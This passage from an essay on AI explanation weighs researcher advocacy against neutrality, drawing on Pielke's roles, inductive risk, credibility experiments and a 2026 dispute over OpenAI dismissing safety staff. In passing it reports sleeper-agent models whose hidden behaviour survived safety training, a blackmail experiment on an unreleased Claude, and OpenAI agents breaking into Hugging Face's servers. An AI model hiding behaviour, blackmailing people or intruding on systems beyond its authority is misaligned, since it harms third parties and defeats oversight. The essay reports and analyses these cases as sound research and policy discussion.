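Moller's possible answer is that alarming results can serve a company too. She cites Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that survived ordinary safety training. On her account, if the worst dangers are invisible from outside, the public needs people who can look inside, and those people mostly work for the companies. Anthropic then developed ways of detecting such behaviour, so it had reported both the danger and a way to find it. She may be right about the effect on the company's reputation. But if both reassuring and alarming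 results count as self-promotion, the charge fits anything a company could publish and can't help readers decide which results to believe. Moller herself says none of this disproves the science.

### Critics can be advocates too

A system's critics can choose which explanation to give, just as its defenders can. A migrants' campaign group could use the last comparison in the loan table to announce that the lender refused a woman because she had moved house. That explanation would be as true and as selective as the lender's letter about her missed payment. ProPublica's accusation that COMPAS depended on race carried a related risk, because it relied on a simplified model.

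Academic critics can also claim more than their data show. Palod and colleagues write in their abstract that written reasoning makes people accept a model's answers whether or not they are correct. But people who saw the reasoning accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation (54.0% and 54.2%), and they accepted more of the correct ones. They also judged answers as accurately as the group that saw arguments for and against. All three researchers had also signed a paper whose title urges people to stop treating such text as a model's thinking. That is a reason to check their abstract against their results table, though it doesn't make the experiment wrong.

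Moller's essay ends by inviting readers to subscribe to *Interpreted*, her new publication about who explains AI systems and whose interests the explanations serve. She says it is free from commercial pressure to make any company look trustworthy. But it depends on readers who think such explanations need scrutiny, so she has an interest in finding self-serving ones. That interest does not refute her argument, just as Anthropic's revenue does not refute its experiments.

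All accounts deserve equal scrutiny, but some selective ones do more harm than others. If a campaign group misrepresents the loan formula, the lender can publish the full formula and show what the group left out. An applicant who receives a selective letter from the lender usually can't do this, because the lender holds the model and the records. The organisation that controls the evidence should therefore have to disclose more of it than its critics do.

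### Questions that reveal advocacy

Anyone who receives an explanation can ask who chose the comparison and, if the explainer did, ask for the result under a different one. If the main reason stays the same under several sensible comparisons, the choice probably didn't matter much. In the loan example, the main reason changes with each comparison. A regulator could also fix the comparison in advance, for example by making lenders compare every refused applicant with the average approved one. This would be somewhat arbitrary, but lenders could no longer tailor the comparison to each complaint.

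Recipients should also ask what the explainer left out, because they are unlikely to notice omissions on their own. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one piece each of an AI system's reasoning about a moral situation, having inserted flaws into some of the pieces. People reported an error in 69.0% of cases when the reasoning contradicted itself and 66.3% when it contained an invented detail, but only 39.4% when it skipped an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the flawless pieces, so some of their correct reports were probably guesses. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. AI reviewers may not solve the problem, since the language models in the study were also much worse at spotting omissions than other flaws.

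Asking directly what an explanation leaves out is more reliable than reading it carefully. The applicant could ask the lender to list every input that lowered her score, and a regulator could ask a company for the analyses it did not present.

Readers can also ask whether the organisation would have published the opposite result. A reassuring test result is weak evidence if the company would have withheld a worrying one. Researchers can address this by registering their predictions before they collect data. Marusich and colleagues registered a prediction that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy, then reported that accuracy barely changed and that the most persuasive wording did not produce the most reliance. Similarly, before running a safety test, a company could give an outside evaluator its test plan and the result that would count as a failure.

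The remaining question is who can repeat the work. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeats part of the emotion study on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic had not released the stories used in its study, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones to the same design.

The emotion patterns in Gemma were arranged much as they were in Claude. The main difference among Gemma's patterns again correlated with how pleasant people find each emotion (0.72, compared with 0.81 in the original study). The correlation with how intense people find each emotion was about as strong as in the original (0.67 and 0.66), but it appeared only with the full list of emotions and in the model's later layers, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. Much of the arrangement was already present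 in the numbers Gemma uses to represent individual words, before any further processing. This fits the original paper's description of the arrangement as not particularly surprising.

The finding that matters most for safety is that the patterns change behaviour, and Hollowell did not test it. Researchers could test it on an open model like Gemma, but Anthropic ran the blackmail experiment on a version of Claude that it never released, so nobody outside the company can repeat that experiment unless Anthropic gives them access.

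## Deciding whether researchers should serve the public or stay neutral

Researchers who test their explanations carefully and avoid disguised advocacy still have to decide whom their work is for. Some study AI systems out of curiosity. Others want to give neutral advice to decision-makers, help the public hold powerful organisations to account, or stop AI from doing serious harm. These aims compete for the same people and money, and pursuing one can make another harder. For example, a researcher who campaigns against a benefits agency's model may find it harder to advise a court about that model later.

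### Four aims and the case for each

The computer scientist David Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, responds to the field's turn toward pragmatism with a story about Venetian glass. In 1609 Galileo ground lenses from Murano glass, improved the new Dutch spyglass from threefold to twentyfold magnification and showed it to the Venetian Senate. The senators, who could now see ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed the instrument at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity because scientists have, for the first time, a second example of intelligence, and they can take this one apart to study what thinking or belief is.

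When a reader objected that Galileo was pursuing the great scientific question of his day, Bau agreed and revised the text. The story therefore supports work on important questions that have no immediate use, not the broader claim that scientists should study whatever interests them. It is also a single famous success, and people don't tell stories about curiosity that led nowhere. Bau thinks the most important interpretability research, ahead of pure science, is the kind that expands what people themselves understand, so that they can still make sense of the world when AI does much of the thinking.

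In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, bases the case for preventing harm on timing. He argues that nobody can halt the technology's progress but that people can influence the order in which they build things: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a response to a funder's request for proposals, raises a more specific fear, that a powerful AI will deliberately do something destructive that nobody wanted. It argues that this would be unlikely if people had a reasonably complete account of how the network was thinking. Yet the research it recommends is work that a scientist motivated by curiosity might well do too, the close study of tiny parts of networks without much concern for whether the methods scale.

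One argument for neutral advice is democratic. Judges, regulators and ministers have the authority to decide, and people can appeal their decisions or vote them out. If researchers, whom nobody elected, give everyone the same account of the evidence, the decision stays with those who must answer for it, and both sides of a dispute can use the research.

People who want research to serve public accountability point out that it already helps some groups much more than others. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* matches six families of explanation methods with the groups they suit best. Circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders suit only developers, and only counterfactual explanations suit the people affected by decisions. A refused loan applicant also can't pay for research the way a company can. Researchers who follow the available money and methods will therefore help the organisations that have to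 answer for AI more than the people questioning them.

### Pielke's roles

The political scientist Roger Pielke has a scheme that shows where these aims differ. As a review in American Scientist explains, it comes from a grid, one side of which concerns democracy. On one view of democracy, interest groups compete and scientists put their knowledge at the service of one of them. On the other, experts clarify the options and leave the choice to others. The grid produces four roles:

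- a pure scientist publishes findings and leaves their use to other people
- a science arbiter answers the factual questions that a decision-maker asks
- an issue advocate argues for a particular course of action
- an honest broker sets out the options and their consequences

*Devaluing Science* (Adler, 2007) quotes Pielke's description of the honest broker as someone who tries "to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice".

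Suppose researchers find that a lender's model probably uses applicants' sex. A pure scientist would publish the result. An arbiter would tell the regulator how many decisions would change if the model didn't have that information. An advocate would urge the regulator to ban the model. An honest broker would compare a ban with retraining the model, replacing it with a simpler one, or having people review its refusals.

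Pielke accepts open advocacy as a legitimate part of democracy. He is troubled by a fifth role, which he calls the "Stealth Issue Advocate" in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*: an expert who disguises advocacy as pure science or factual advice. In the lending case, this might be someone who publishes a dry technical note but picks the one comparison that makes a ban look unavoidable.

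| Aim | Closest role | Who chooses the questions | Does the researcher recommend action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Pure scientist | The researcher | No |
| Neutral advice | Science arbiter or honest broker | Mostly the decision-maker | No |
| Public accountability | Honest broker to the public, or issue advocate | Affected people and those who speak for them | Only as an advocate |
| Preventing harm | Any of the four | The researcher, guided by what seems most dangerous | Often, for example to delay a release |

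Someone can work for public accountability without being an advocate, by acting as an honest broker who informs the public's decisions. But an honest broker still has to decide which options to present. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* notes that Pielke compares the role to a travel website that offers policies instead of flights. It prefers Charles Lindblom's idea of a "thoughtful partisan", who admits that the work serves some interests and values more than others. Such a partisan tries to help people solve a shared problem without trying to narrow their choices. This seems to describe well a researcher who works openly for loan applicants and still publishes the results that favour the lender.

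### Neutral about what?

Researchers might try to be neutral when they choose questions, weigh evidence, or recommend action. They cannot choose questions neutrally, because time spent on one question is time taken from another. Neutrality about action is easy, since they can decline to say what anyone should do. Most of the philosophical dispute is about weighing evidence.

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements when they decide whether to accept a hypothesis. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

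The invented regulator's case gives the argument numbers. If p is the chance that a system is unlawful, withdrawing the system costs less on average when

p > (cost of withdrawing a lawful system) / (cost of withdrawing a lawful system + cost of leaving an unlawful one running)

For the regulator this is 20/(20 + 100), or about 17%. For the company, which reverses the two costs, it is 100/(100 + 20), or about 83%. A system that the explanation method flags has a 69% chance of being unlawful. A researcher who announces that the system is unlawful has set a standard the regulator would accept and the company would not. If the researcher instead announces that the evidence is insufficient, the company would accept the standard and the regulator would not.

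Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report the 69% probability and let each decision-maker judge how bad a mistake would be. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and thought that reporting the probability still means accepting the claim that it is 69%. Heather Douglas has since strengthened Rudner's argument by showing that similar judgements come up throughout a study, for example when a scientist has to classify a borderline tissue sample.

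The 69% also depends on such judgements. It holds if the method flags 18 of the 20 unlawful systems and 8 of the 80 lawful ones. Suppose the results for another 8 lawful systems were ambiguous. If the researcher counts those as flagged, a flagged system's chance of being unlawful falls to 18/34, or 53%. A defender of Jeffrey would report both figures, which works here because both lie between 17% and 83%, so neither the regulator nor the company would change its mind. But a forum that required 60% would need to know which figure to use. Researchers also cannot always hand their borderline cases to the forum. When Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts for misconduct, no forum could have checked each doubtful one.

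The argument from inductive risk therefore shows that weighing evidence sometimes requires a value judgement, but it doesn't justify bias. Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but not to count as evidence, so hoping that a lender has broken the law is no reason to believe it has. The argument is also compatible with neutrality about action, because a researcher can set a standard of proof and still decline to recommend a penalty. It adds nothing new about the choice of research questions, since defenders of value-free science have generally accepted that values play a part there.

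Defenders of neutrality are right to worry about researchers who quietly build their own values into a result that the public then takes as fact. Where possible, researchers should ask the forum how much harm each kind of error would do before they set the standard of evidence. Otherwise, they should publish the standard they used and show how the result would change under a different one.

### Explanation for citizens

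In *Beyond Transparency*, the Oxford political theorist Zeynep Pamuk calls for explanations that help the public scrutinise those in power. Pamuk argues that the usual kinds of explanation are supposed to empower people but make them dependent in new ways.

A counterfactual explanation helps people get a better decision, but they have to take its advice on trust. Pamuk imagines a child-protection algorithm that tells parents how to keep their child, for example by giving up alcohol, getting mental health treatment or moving house. They could hardly refuse when they might lose their child, even if the advice made no sense to them. The state would gain power over their private lives, and the advice would suggest that the parents were at fault, not the system. This objection is weaker when the explanation exposes a mistake, such as a payment wrongly recorded as missed, because the person affected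 then doesn't have to change her life.

Publishing a system's technical details makes people dependent on experts to interpret them, and these experts often work for the companies that built the system. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about the tool it uses to screen reports of child maltreatment, releasing data and methods and commissioning outside evaluations. The tool's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, while other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions, which staff had offset by distrusting those predictions. Pamuk objects that the argument stayed among academics and that county officials never defended the trade-offs behind the tool in a public forum that could reach the families it affected most.

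Pamuk wants officials to give a "system-level justification" that explains why they set up the system, what they told it to optimise, how well it does so, and who gains and loses. They would defend the system by political standards such as fairness, since a system can be lawful and still unacceptable. England's exam algorithm gave almost 40% of students lower grades than they expected. According to Pamuk, it broke no law, but people could connect the harm to particular choices once the government had explained its aims. The head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department resigned.

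Another example is "Catch and Revoke", an American policy announced in March 2025 that uses AI to search foreign students' social media posts for signs of support for terrorist groups. Pamuk cites a report of 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. A counterfactual explanation might tell students which phrases to avoid, but this would mainly teach them to censor themselves. Pamuk would ask how officials defined support for terrorism, whose posts they used to train the system, and how they weighed wrongful revocations against missed sympathisers.

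Most of these are questions for officials, and no study of a network's internal activity could answer them. Interpretability researchers could still check the officials' answers. If officials said the system did not treat Quran verses as suspicious, a researcher with access could add verses to harmless posts and see whether the scores rose. But the public would then depend on that researcher, so Pamuk's proposal reduces dependence on experts without ending it. Pamuk also accepts that the proposal can fail if nobody pays attention or people have no effective way to punish officials.

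### Can an explanation be apolitical?

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, doubts that any explanation can be neutral, because people always explain things with some outcome in mind. A mathematically defined explanation gives everyone the same answer, but Sarkar considers this a weak kind of objectivity, like calling a speech objective because everyone hears the same words. Choosing the definition is still a political decision. Sarkar expects the problem to get worse if future models learn to favour explanations that keep people using them.

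The loan example supports Sarkar on the choice of definition, because the lender could blame any of the three inputs by picking a suitable comparison. But once someone has fixed the comparison, the calculation has one right answer, which the lender's opponents can check. This may be a weak kind of objectivity, but it is very useful to a court. Sarkar's argument is therefore strong against neutrality in choosing what to explain, but much weaker against neutrality in weighing evidence.

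### Does taking sides cost credibility?

Critics of a public mission fear that it turns researchers into advocates who stop looking once they find a result that suits their cause. Company researchers face the same temptation to stop at results that suit their employers, so the risk is a reason for checks on all researchers. Critics also fear that researchers who take sides will lose the trust that makes their findings useful, and experiments have tested whether this happens.

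John Kotcher of George Mason University and colleagues published the best-known study of whether advocacy harms scientists' credibility in 2017. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that 1,235 Americans read about a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, who had posted a statement on Facebook. Wilson lost no credibility by discussing policy options, urging people to act or making one specific recommendation. According to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*, five of the six statements harmed neither his credibility nor that of his colleagues, and the exception was a call for new nuclear power plants. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) quotes the climate scientist Simon Donner, who welcomed the study but warned against treating it as "a green light" to say anything without thinking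 about the repercussions.

Later experiments showed more clearly that academics lose credibility when they express partisan views. When 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists rated invented academics, they found the politically neutral ones most credible. The more strongly an academic's posts leaned left or right, the less credible people found both the academic and the research, and the less they wanted to read it. People who held opposing views reacted most strongly.

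These results are compatible, because recommending a policy in one's own field differs from displaying a political allegiance. An interpretability researcher can probably say that agencies should test their models for bias without losing much trust, but would risk more by attacking the political party that bought them. This is an extrapolation, since neither experiment involved AI researchers. Both also measured first impressions of strangers online, whereas a judge who hears an expert questioned for a day has much more information.

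### Arrangements that make bias easier to correct

If researchers can't be neutral about everything, institutions can at least limit the damage, most easily by disclosing interests. Sarkar's paper lists an affiliation with Microsoft Research on its first page, so readers can see a possible interest, but they can't tell from this whether it affected the argument.

A commitment to publish does more, because it prevents a company from withholding a result it dislikes. Before the work began, the company and the evaluator would agree that the evaluator would publish whatever it found. They would need an exception for dangerous or private material, and someone other than the company should decide what it covers. METR had no such guarantee for its October review, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

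Independent funding removes the pressure to please the organisation under investigation. But funders have their own aims, and a grant doesn't give researchers access to a model its developer keeps private.

A regulator could make use of bias by giving two teams the same model and records, and asking one to show that the model discriminates and the other to show that it doesn't. Similarly, Pielke says that honest brokers are sometimes unnecessary because advocacy groups together cover the available choices. Using opposing teams works only if they have similar access, skill and money, which is rarely true of an applicant and a bank.

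In English civil courts, Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules requires expert witnesses to help the court on matters within their expertise, and this duty overrides any obligation to the side that instructs or pays them. The expert's report must state the substance of the instructions. Where opinion varies, it must summarise the range of views and give reasons for the expert's own. The other side can send written questions. The judge can order the experts to meet and list their points of disagreement, or make both sides share one expert.

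This model is attractive because it settles whom experts must serve when loyalties conflict, while letting them hold opinions and be paid by one side. But each side usually still picks its own expert and can look for one with convenient views. The duty also works partly because a judge enforces it, and an evaluator who reports to the public has no judge. A regulator could fill that role by requiring any evaluator paid by a company to accept an overriding duty to the regulator, and by refusing reports from evaluators who break it.

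### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows how duties to an employer and to an outside evaluator can conflict. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI asked METR to investigate. METR published its report in late August. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. About three weeks later OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

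All three dispute their dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and never put the reason in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says she was dismissed over access to an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say that she had received this access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had reported a sensitive message within minutes of opening it by accident.

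OpenAI says the three employees it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said that each had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader agreed "strongly" with the recommendations in the employees' letter, which include keeping outside auditors inside the company. METR declined to comment. Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons.

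Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI and the people it dismissed both have an interest in looking justified. OpenAI may also have good reasons to keep details private, since its records could contain other people's data or information that would help attackers. But documents could settle one disagreement. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the investigation. Someone independent could compare the policies in force on each date with what the three shared.

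Even if OpenAI is right about all three, Korbak was in a difficult position because METR needed frank answers from him, while OpenAI alone decided how frank he could be and could punish him for going further. The letter warns that other employees may now be afraid to speak. An employee who fears dismissal has a reason to tell an evaluator less, and the evaluator may never learn what was left out.

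The English rule would not have protected Korbak, because METR was the expert and he was an employee of the client who gave METR information. People in his position need their own protection. Before an investigation starts, the company and the evaluator could agree in writing what employees may share, and name someone outside the company to rule on doubtful cases within a day or so. The company would promise not to punish anyone for an honest answer within those terms. If it dismissed an employee who had helped the evaluator, it would have to give the same outsider written reasons. It could still dismiss people who leaked its secrets, but it would have to show the outsider that they had done so.
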